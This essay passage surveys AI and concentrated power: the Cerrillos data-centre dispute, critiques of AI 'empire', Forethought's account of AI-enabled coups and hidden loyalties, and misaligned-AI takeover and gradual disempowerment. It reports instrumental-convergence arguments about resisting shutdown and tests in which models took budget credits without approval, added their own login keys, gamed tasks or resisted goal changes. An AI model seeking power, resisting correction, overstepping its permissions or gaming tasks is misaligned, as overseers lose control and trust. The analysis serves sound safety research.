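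Google has since proposed a different design for the same site. According to OhMyGeek!'s *Google evita la evaluación ambiental de su nuevo data center en Cerrillos* (2026), the new data centre would have 63 air-cooling units that use no water, and 44 backup generators with 695.9 tonnes of stored diesel. In January 2026 a government decree raised the threshold for an environmental assessment from 80 tonnes of stored diesel to 1,000, and on 16 October the regulator ruled that the project needs no assessment.

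Campaigners had already complained to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in August. They noted that the decree multiplied the limits for storing fuel but not those for producing or disposing of it, and that data centres only store fuel. This selective increase makes it plausible that officials in Chile's elected government had data centres in mind when the government changed the limits, but it does not show that Google asked for the change.

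The residents won their fight over water use but then lost much of their say in the project. One woman had been able to get part of the first approval overturned. According to the campaigners' letter, under the procedure Google used this time, the regulator relies on the company's own information, the public takes no part, and no third party has standing to object. An audit of water use alone would record an improvement and miss this loss of contestability.

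Opponents now object to the noise, heat and risk of diesel contamination, and they want the regional government to pay for an independent study. In El Ciudadano's *Google's Data Center Project in Cerrillos Faces Strong Objections* (2026), the campaigner Lucio Cuenca says most of the services from Chile's data centres go to global trade and finance. Chile has 36 operating data centres and 34 more planned, so the new rule affects far more than one site.

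The dispute fits the causal claim fairly well but supports the historical one less, because the history that mattered most was Chile's recent past. Hao points out that the country's dictatorship privatised almost all of its water, and Cerrillos had one of the few public sources left.

### Conquest, consent and China

Colonial powers conquered, enslaved and killed people on an enormous scale, and no AI company has done anything comparable. Mohamed and colleagues can reply that coloniality refers to what remains after the conquest. *AI Empire* (Tacheva and Ramasubramanian, 2023) defines empire as a network of companies, states and infrastructure with no single ruler. Its examples of technological empires include Spotify, which has little in common with colonial conquerors. These definitions avoid the objection, but they also remove much of what makes the word "empire" alarming.

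Hao has a stronger reply. The East India Company also began with trade, and she describes how its economic leverage became political leverage, until it could do as it liked. But the Company also had its own army, and trade alone probably would not have won it Bengal. In Mann's terms, it had military as well as economic power. AI companies would need a state to supply force, which may be why Hao is so worried about their alliance with the American government.

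Another objection is that millions of people use chatbots willingly and many governments compete for data centres. But one person's consent does not cover another's. A student who uses a chatbot can't consent for the novelist whose book helped to train it, and ministers in Santiago may welcome a project that people in Cerrillos oppose. Some governments may also have few alternatives. Mohamed and colleagues quote a prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that poorer countries will have to bargain with whichever of China or the United States supplies their AI software, and will become its economic dependants. Still, states can refuse, an option colonial subjects did not have. India, Indonesia and South Africa declined to sign an international declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit.

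Chinese developers complicate the claim that the whole system comes from Western colonialism. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian include Alibaba and ByteDance in AI empire, but also list white supremacy and a largely Western understanding of technology among its roots. China was itself a target of European and Japanese imperialism. If Chinese companies extract data and labour in similar ways, capital, scale and state support probably explain more than descent from European empires does. Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against reducing the world to "West and the rest".

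The critics also disagree about remedies. Mohamed and colleagues want developers to design systems together with the communities that will use them. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian think reform from within is "doomed to failure". Events in Cerrillos offer some support to each side. A court stopped Google from pumping the aquifer, but two years later a decree removed the review that had made the lawsuit possible.

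### Superintelligence as a claim to authority

AI companies often say that they are building systems far more capable than people, which could cure diseases or end humanity. Hao interprets this as a claim to rule, in which each company promises heaven, warns of hell, and says that only it can be trusted to know which path leads to which. She told The Creative Process that the mission brings talent and capital together, removes regulation and dissent, and is vague enough for whoever is in charge to reinterpret at will. She argued in an interview with the news site Bianet that talk of utopia and apocalypse also hides the harm the industry is already doing to workers and the environment.

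Safety researchers answer that a warning can serve the speaker's interests and still be true, so it should be investigated anyway. Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote about the danger before OpenAI existed, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it. Many safety researchers also want governments to slow or stop the most advanced projects, which would leave the companies with less money and influence.

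Hao's criticism is more effective against a further step in the companies' reasoning. Even if superintelligence is possible and dangerous, it does not follow that a particular company should build it first, or that its executives should decide what risks everyone else will face. Many safety researchers also reject that step, and think that who controls AI systems matters more as the systems become more capable.

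## The case that a few people could seize power with AI

Kenyan data labellers have little leverage because their employers can replace them within days. Generals and senior officials have far more, because a ruler who loses their support may soon lose power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make generals replaceable too. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of very capable AI, defines an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of power by one person or a small group of people using advanced AI. This could happen in an established democracy.

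### Why rulers need other people

Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the power stations running, and any of these people can refuse, stall or warn others. In August 1991, a group of Soviet hardliners, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to take over the government in Moscow. They formally commanded most of the country's military and security forces, and they sent tanks into the city. But officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where the hardliners' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

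Forethought says that mature democracies rarely experience even an attempted military coup, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Even a colonel who wanted to join a coup would probably stay in barracks if he thought another regiment would fire on him. Someone who commanded an army of robots would not need human soldiers to join the coup.

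Large civilian projects need people too. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs a project that big must convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a few people could run projects of that size without convincing anyone.

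Human refusal is not a very reliable check. As Hadshar notes, the Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979 and found enough people to do the killing. But human refusal does create uncertainty, because some soldiers will obey a terrible order and others won't, and a ruler can't be sure in advance which. Thousands of copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse. An AI army that reliably refused illegal orders could therefore be a stronger check than a human one, and Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists that they are legal. Much then depends on who decides what the model will refuse.

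### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, cyber offence and other skills useful for seizing power, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought identifies three risk factors.

One risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. Nobody has to plot for this to happen. In one of Forethought's examples, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief, so it seems reasonable for the robots to obey him. They are also supposed to obey the law, but in the rush nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out some of his illegal orders.

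It's hard to write a rule that prevents this. If a president and a supreme court disagree about whether an order is lawful, the robots need some way to choose between them. They may also lack the information to judge an order. A robot told to close a road can't easily tell whether it is protecting a parade or trapping the legislature. Robots that refused every doubtful order might be useless in a war, so generals have a legitimate reason to want obedient ones.

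An AI system with a hidden loyalty would, like a human spy, appear to serve the institution that uses it while advancing someone else's interests. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, though it could also be an official or a foreign government. Researchers have already trained AI systems to deceive users about their intentions, but in 2025 Forethought judged this deception basic and easy to discover. It worries that outside auditors may in future have weaker AI tools than the company they are inspecting and too little access to its models. Hidden loyalties are the most speculative of the three factors, because detection methods will improve too.

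The remaining factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If everyone had equally capable AI, rivals could keep one another in check. Forethought expects access to narrow, partly because there may be fewer frontier developers and because fewer people at each one may be able to use its best models. AI researchers currently need those models for their work, so many employees know what the models can do. If AI takes over the research, employees may lose access, and a handful of executives or officials could be the only people who know. Such a group could also understate what its systems can do.

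Exclusive access makes the other two factors worse, because the people best placed to hide a loyalty in an AI system would also have the best tools for detecting it. Such access is dangerous even if no army uses AI. Forethought thinks a leader with far better strategic advice and propaganda than anyone else could dismantle a democracy in familiar ways, such as exploiting gaps in the constitution.

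### How a coup differs from an AI takeover

Safety researchers have written much more about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people they are meant to serve. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) present the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's version of the argument. They argue that AI will surpass human ability, that it will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. They expect this to cause human extinction.

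| | AI-enabled coup | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpasses human experts | Yes | Yes |
| Armies and governments depend on AI | Makes it much easier | Makes it much easier |
| Whose goals the AI pursues | Those of a leader or small group | Its own, which nobody intended |
| Alignment has to fail | No | Yes |
| Most people lose the ability to resist | Yes | Yes |
| Who ends up in charge | A few people | AI systems |

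A takeover by misaligned AI and a takeover by a few people using AI both require AI that can overpower human institutions, and both become easier once those institutions run on AI. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes countries whose armies depend entirely on AI for protection against one another's AI. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. If they were aligned, whoever gave them orders could use the same force. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the group's earlier forecast of a race to build superhuman AI had only two endings, extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

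The two stories differ most over alignment. Making AI follow instructions reduces the risk of an AI takeover, but also gives a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. As 80,000 Hours points out, people who want power may hesitate to use AI that could turn on them. Alignment research removes that deterrent unless developers also limit what anyone can instruct the AI to do. The two stories could also combine if a leader staged a coup with AI that only seemed aligned, then ruled until the AI removed him.

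In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar reports that some people doubt it is worth distinguishing human takeover from AI takeover. Most takeover scenarios involve power-seeking by both humans and AI, so people may not be able to tell the two apart at the time. Some critics add that most of the value of the future is lost whoever wins, but that goes too far, since even a cruel human ruler would probably want some other people to be alive. The overlap has a practical benefit, because an audit that looks for tampering with an AI system's goals could reveal either that the system secretly serves a person or that it has goals nobody chose.

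### Losing control without a coup

A coup in one country would not by itself give anyone control of the future. Extreme AI-driven power concentration, as Stead and Hobbs define it, requires much more. AI has to enable a single actor or small group to acquire power, and they have to use it to severely disempower a majority of people. The disempowerment then has to become entrenched, so that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

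An actor could acquire the power gradually, through a growing lead in AI, or very quickly, if AI began to improve itself in one laboratory. An actor could also acquire it almost at once by hacking or forcibly taking over systems that other people had built. An actor could have this power without meeting the definition. For example, a company might earn a large share of the world's income from AI while courts and elected governments still controlled what it could do.

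Entrenchment separates these scenarios from most past tyrannies. Stead and Hobbs mention several checks that have ended or restrained regimes, including rival countries, the leader's death and the population's ability to withhold labour. AI could weaken each of them. A country with a large enough lead in AI would have no serious rivals, AI systems could go on applying a dead ruler's values, and strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. This part of the definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe entrenchment in time. Many regimes have looked permanent until shortly before they fell, and if one really were permanent, proof would come too late to be useful. Researchers would have to watch for earlier signs, such as an army that could operate without human soldiers.

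None of the three parts requires an illegal act. In 80,000 Hours' profile, Hadshar imagines an American company, Apex AI, whose systems become as good as people at AI research in 2029. Competitors in China are close behind, so the US government merges all American AI development into one project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

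By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The proposal fails after the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would let China overtake the United States and cause the economy to collapse. The models are slightly biased towards Apex, but weaker AI systems can't detect the bias. Voters who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are told that it serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives could take over the council by force but don't need to, because its decisions already favour them.

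The United States in this story could still hold elections with honestly counted votes, but Hadshar gives reasons why elections might stop mattering. If the economy changes completely within a year, a vote every four years comes too late to affect most decisions. Governments also benefit financially from keeping voters healthy and educated, because voters work and pay taxes, but that incentive disappears if AI companies pay nearly all the tax. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a handful of people could end up controlling the political decisions that matter, partly by shaping the information everyone else receives. Much the same could happen with nobody in control, through the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe.

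The tax argument has a partial precedent in countries that rely on oil revenue. Many of them are autocracies whose rulers depend little on their citizens' earnings. Yet Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the loss of a financial incentive. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and in Hadshar's scenario much of that dependence could disappear too.

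### The November 2026 estimates

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post in Forethought's newsletter, estimates how likely these routes are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that the alignment problem is solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. The post also appears on the forum LessWrong under the pseudonym nonplus.

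These are one person's structured judgements. The author says they combine "gut estimates" with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Dividing a hard question into routes can expose inconsistencies and show other people where they disagree, but it can't make the inputs more accurate, and there are no past cases to check them against.

The 23 per cent estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives and that the alignment problem is solved. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence this century is 80 per cent likely, and that if it arrives, there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is solved. The chance that both conditions are met and this outcome follows is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent. A full estimate would also include the chance that a few people gain control without superintelligence, or with AI that is only partly aligned.

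The ranking of the routes is more informative than the total. Most of the risk comes from routes that involve a head of government. In one of the two most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus puts this figure low mainly because a company's own government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

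The emphasis of the argument changes if an autocrat's country pulls ahead in AI. The 2025 paper mostly describes people who seize a state, but he already has one. His soldiers may obey him for ordinary reasons, and he needs AI mainly to dominate other countries and make his position permanent. Rules that stop a Western executive from building a disloyal army would not constrain him.

### Would anyone be able to stop it?

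Coups also fail for reasons other than soldiers disobeying. Once plotters hold the capital, they need judges, regional governments, banks and foreign states to accept their authority. In Moscow in 1991, Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, refused to recognise the hardliners and called for a general strike. Even if robots had cleared the parliament building, they could not have made the hardliners legitimate or staffed the country's factories.

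Forethought replies that strikes may not work against a government that can replace the strikers with AI. Replacing them would require much more automation than the coup itself. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country when other forces stayed out of the way, so an army with some robots might be enough. To ignore a general strike, the new ruler would need machines that could run farms, ports, hospitals and the electricity grid. There could be a period when AI is advanced enough for someone to seize power but they still need people to keep it. Resistance might work then, though the period would be short if robots improved quickly, and dictators have often used threats to make people work.

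Rivals would respond too. 80,000 Hours says that voters, journalists and politicians will try to keep the power they have, provided they can tell what is happening. In June 2026 Cotra wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another in capabilities, so a company that tried to seize power would face others with similar systems. Forethought argues that a few months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. A company might also keep its best model to itself for longer than that. Forethought's argument is reasonable, but it depends on feedback in AI research being strong enough for one company to pull ahead of competitors who are automating their own research at nearly the same time.

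That is one of several assumptions about capabilities. Forethought said in 2025 that all three risk factors needed AI much more advanced than anything then available. AI has since improved a great deal at coding and research, but robot soldiers also require hardware. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It accepts that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. There may also be a low limit on how persuasive AI can become. Some routes to power require fewer of these capabilities than others. An autocrat could use AI to watch his officials without any robots, but a lone executive would need nearly all of these capabilities to defeat a national army.

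*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticises the technology industry's "prophets" for saying that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can make it safe. The coup argument requires only that superintelligence is likely enough to prepare for. It also gives AI executives no special authority, since it counts them among the people most likely to abuse the technology. Several of Forethought's proposals would limit companies straight away, including outside audits and a duty to share information about what their models can do. These proposals help answer critics who might object that the argument directs attention to dictators of the 2030s and away from the power that companies have now.

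The remedies are harder to agree on than the danger, because a measure that restrains one possible ruler can help another. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively prefers that a government lead the first project to build artificial general intelligence. It argues that company boards were not designed to govern political power and that a chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. A single project would also face less pressure to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Yet *AI-Enabled Coups* advises governments against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and in the 2026 estimates, most of the danger comes from heads of government. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot".

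Measures that bind both officials and executives avoid some of this conflict. Forethought wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone stage a coup. A determined leader could try to remove such rules, but would have to do so while still relying on generals, legislators and engineers, who could refuse to cooperate.

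## The case that people could lose influence to AI systems themselves

Safety researchers also worry that people as a whole could lose influence to AI systems, whereas a coup would leave at least one person in charge. This could happen abruptly, if AI with goals nobody intended took control, or gradually, if companies and governments came to rely on AI for so much that they no longer needed most people.

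### Why an AI system might seek power

The abrupt route depends on an idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that some things help with almost any goal. An AI system trying to cure a disease will fail if someone switches it off, and so will one trying to corner the wheat market. Both would also benefit from more money and computers. If AI systems act on this, they may resist shutdown and gather resources whatever their goals.

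Turner, Smith and colleagues turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They imagine an agent that moves between states of the world and earns some reward in each. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward in the long run. They hold the layout of the world fixed, vary the rewards and ask what the optimal policies have in common.

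Suppose a robot in a hallway can switch itself off for good, or go to the kitchen or the garden and stay there. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Switching off earns the most in two of the six, and staying on is better in the other four, because staying on leaves two possible outcomes and switching off leaves only one. This is true even if the robot has no survival instinct.

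The theorem also applies to much larger worlds. Roughly, suppose the lasting outcomes that one choice leads to include a copy of those that another leads to. If the rewards are shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way, the first choice is better at least as often as the second. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guaranteed share of shuffles that favor the choice with more outcomes from half to three-quarters in one small example. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice for Pac-Man.

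Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it like this:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can't affect because it is already there. The average is over all the reward functions being considered. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get, and the fraction keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the robot has a POWER of 1/2 once it is off and 2/3 while it can still choose between the kitchen and the garden.

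This result applies to optimal policies, and trained models are rarely optimal. A model trained with rewards may not go on to maximise them either. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But counting shuffles still treats every assignment of rewards alike, while developers try to choose good ones. If they succeed, it matters little that most of the alternatives would have been dangerous.

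*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a different step. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, the agent may not pursue it, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks to get it. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would disempower humanity to reach their goals.

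*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may not help much in predicting what agents will do, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. The paper finds it more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

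### How current models behave

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on office-style computer tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a cloud service's budget was running out, and the model had to keep the service from slowing down. It could scale the service back and ask for more money, or it could take credits from another team without approval.

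The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the cases. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, so that a model could finish only by breaking the rules, the rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version of the tasks. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This looks more like cutting corners to finish a job than gaining power for later use, and some of the shortcuts had little to do with power.

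Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and checked whether any took more access than a task required, for instance by adding their own login key. After correcting for the automated judges' mistakes, they estimated rates between zero and about 5 per cent for each model. The judges caught every case when models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to the judges missing such behaviour. Models gamed the task or resisted changes to their goals more often than they took extra access.

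Low rates in tests like these are reassuring about ordinary office work. They are weaker evidence about the situation that worries safety researchers most, because neither test offered a model anything close to absolute power, which is where Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to matter. Developers have also released more capable models since then. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes measuring separately whether a model prefers power when it has no task. Instrumental convergence doesn't predict that preference, so finding it would point to a different problem in training.

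### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. People steer institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because institutions depend on human work, money and attention. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this unintentional influence because no society has ever been without it.

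In the economy, people have influence through their wages. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. A café opens early because its customers have jobs to go to and wages to spend. If AI did those jobs more cheaply, the customers would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what they want. A company that kept people in charge of its purchasing and investment might also lose to a faster rival that left those decisions to AI. Expectations could speed this up, since students who think AI will soon do accounting won't train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to automate. Wages may be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

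The state depends on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. Officials also soften rules when they apply them. If AI both drafted and applied laws, the laws could become too complicated for citizens to understand without help from more AI.

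Culture has depended on people to repeat its ideas, so a belief that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, so ideas could spread without doing people any good. One possible example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and gave moody or hostile replies. Users posted the conversations, which ended up in later training data, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence that culture can spread without a human audience, since people shared the conversations because they found them fascinating.

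Using one institution to correct another can still leave people with less influence. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody would go hungry, but citizens would lose leverage over the government and it would gain leverage over them, because they would depend on it for income and it would no longer depend on them for money. Asking the state to protect people from manipulative AI content would also give it more power over them, because officials would decide what people may hear. Companies can meanwhile use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

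Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that power would pass to the shareholders who own AI systems, not to the systems themselves. They argue that owners may be unable to supervise work that is too fast and complex for people to follow. They also cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which lost power during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. But the aristocracy lost power to other people, mainly entrepreneurs, so the comparison does not show owners losing power to machines.

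Retired people are harder to explain with this theory. They do little paid work, yet in many democracies they receive large pensions and politicians court them. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old and who staff the institutions that enforce pensioners' rights. Nobody knows how well votes would protect a population in which almost everyone was economically unnecessary.

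### The comparison with oil states

Political scientists call a country whose government relies mainly on income such as oil revenue a rentier state. Its rulers can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Writers on AI use the term "intelligence curse" for the danger that the same could happen in a country whose government relies on taxes from AI companies.

The effect on tax revenue could be large. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

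(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of income, the maximum is about 46 per cent of GDP. If workers receive only 10 per cent of income, the maximum falls below 10 per cent of GDP.

The comparison with oil has weaknesses. Many oil states were autocracies before they found oil, and political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame. Some Gulf monarchies also pay for their citizens' healthcare and education while giving them little political influence. In Bales's terms, this is closer to disenfranchisement than to incapacitation, so the comparison gives more reason to fear losing control than to fear destitution.

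Oil states also sell to customers abroad who still earn wages. If AI replaced workers everywhere, those customers would be gone, and it isn't clear who would buy what AI produced. Another difference is that governments usually own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational companies can move digital assets to countries with low taxes. A government that relied on these companies might be weaker than an oil monarchy, because the companies could threaten to leave.

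Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on the units of text that AI models process. Governments would collect it in the country where people use the model, which would make it harder to avoid tax by moving abroad. It would also give governments some reason to want citizens who can afford AI services, because the tax would fall only on final consumers. But if those citizens lived on state benefits, the government would partly be taxing its own payments, and those citizens would have no more leverage than before.

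### Could present harms add up to a collapse?

Kulveit and colleagues mostly discuss what happens when AI becomes good enough to replace people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) starts with harms that fairness researchers already study. It contrasts the "decisive" risk of a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

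Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has flooded public debate with convincing fakes, surveillance has made people afraid to speak, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Hackers then use AI to attack power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets and start riots. Governments can't restore order because nobody trusts what they say, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

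This is the most direct route proposed from the harms studied in fairness research to the catastrophes studied in safety research, so it matters whether each step holds. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step of such a route does not automatically support the others.

| Link | Support for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance, manipulation and rights violations become routine | Spyware used against opposition politicians in Greece and civil society in Poland | A reason to expect this to keep growing in most countries |
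| People stop trusting institutions and censor themselves | Research on several societies links surveillance to self-censorship | Evidence that this makes a society worse at handling emergencies |
| The harms make one another worse | Plausible mechanisms, such as surveillance that provokes unrest | A tested model of how strong the effects are |
| A cyberattack sets off a worldwide crisis | Failures have spread through power grids and financial markets | A reason why separate grids on three continents would all stay down |
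| Society never recovers | The world is more interconnected than past civilisations were | A reason why rebuilding would fail |

Surveillance fits the scenario badly because, although it harms the people under it, it may also help a government keep order during a blackout. A state that watches everyone could become permanent instead of collapsing, which would be a different catastrophe with different warning signs.

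The last link is the weakest. Kasirzadeh uses COVID-19, which disrupted economies around the world, to answer the objection that past civilisations recovered. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly through a connected world. But most economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could share vaccines and supplies, so connections between countries may also help with recovery.

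Long chains of events are also less likely than they feel. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the previous one had, the whole chain would have about a 17 per cent chance. That would still be alarming, and there could be other routes to the same end, but nobody has good estimates for any of the links. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds that the field as a whole has produced few step-by-step accounts of how today's AI could lead to a catastrophe.

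Power explains only part of Kasirzadeh's scenario. Surveillance and rights violations give some people control over others, but the blackout spreads because infrastructure is fragile, and would spread no matter who controlled the grid. Her advice that regulators in different sectors share data on how AI harms combine would be useful even if the worst outcome were only a deep recession.

### Would people resist?

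In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also have balancing feedback, in which a growing harm provokes a reaction that limits it. In his view, both accounts depict people drifting towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

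He expects opposition partly because people respond to what they think is happening. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Likewise, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, it may not matter politically whether AI caused them. People may also organise before the worst effects arrive. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect the technology.

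Jedlička also gives historical examples of workers resisting new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Countries will also differ. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and social security may help it absorb job losses, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

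The charge is partly unfair. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and governments respond with more of it, so resistance can make matters worse. She also mentions balancing feedback in a note, and asks how to recognise when it can no longer contain a crisis. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, but argue that these will become less effective as AI replaces workers and police.

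The best reply to Jedlička is therefore that whether resistance succeeds depends on leverage. The screenwriters could stop production because studios still needed them. The machine-breakers had much less success, and Jedlička himself says the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. People whose work AI already did would have even less leverage.

This reply works only if people wait too long to act. Jedlička's strongest point is that they may act early, while employers and governments still need them, and could win laws that outlast their leverage. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, since they think intervention is still possible and published their warning to encourage it. The criticism weakens gradual disempowerment more as a forecast than as a description of what could happen if nobody acts. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual account for years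 before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

### Does power mean the same thing when an AI system holds it?

Turner and colleagues measure a form of "power to". Their theorem concerns a single agent, and any people in its world are part of the surroundings, so the theorem can't represent power over them. The researchers say they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would disempower others, which is the gap Bales found in the quick argument for AI takeover.

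Weber's definition of power requires a will that can prevail over resistance. If an AI system stopped engineers from shutting it down so that it could finish a project, it would prevail over their resistance. It would also have something close enough to a will for the definition to apply, whether or not it was conscious.

The gradual route is less clear. Suppose an AI system sets a bank's lending rules, no employee understands them, and the bank would fail if it switched the system off. A farmer who is refused a loan has nobody to persuade. The system may have no goal beyond predicting defaults, and the owners profit from the rules but can't safely change them. Perhaps nobody has power over the farmer on Weber's definition, because the rules carry out nobody's will, but the farmer could still be dominated on Young's structural view. People can therefore lose control without any AI system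 gaining power in Weber's sense, and a researcher who looked only for that kind of power would miss the loss.

If an AI system did rule, its power would also be harder to limit than a person's. Human rulers grow old, need allies and fear prison. Constitutions and courts rely on some of these weaknesses, and an AI system might have none of them.

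## Whether power explains all these harms: the argument and its counterexamples

The rejected job applicant, the data labeller in Nairobi and the citizen facing an army of robots have all lost some control over what happens to them, though they may have nothing else in common. In 2023, as ChatGPT was turning AI into a political issue, some people who worried about catastrophe began to argue that nearly every serious harm from AI has the same root cause. They said that a few companies can make decisions that affect much of humanity, and almost nobody can stop them.

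The argument starts from the fact that AI can't hurt anyone until somebody builds and uses it. A handful of companies make most of those decisions, with little oversight. On this view, it hardly matters how capable AI is. If chatbots only mimic understanding, the companies do harm by selling them for work they can't do. If chatbots are close to superintelligence, the same companies are risking everyone's lives. Either way, the answer is to limit the companies through competition law, liability for harmful outputs and controls on AI chips. That would take a coalition of people who disagree about almost everything else. Supporters point to solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), which they say much smaller coalitions have delayed for at least a decade.

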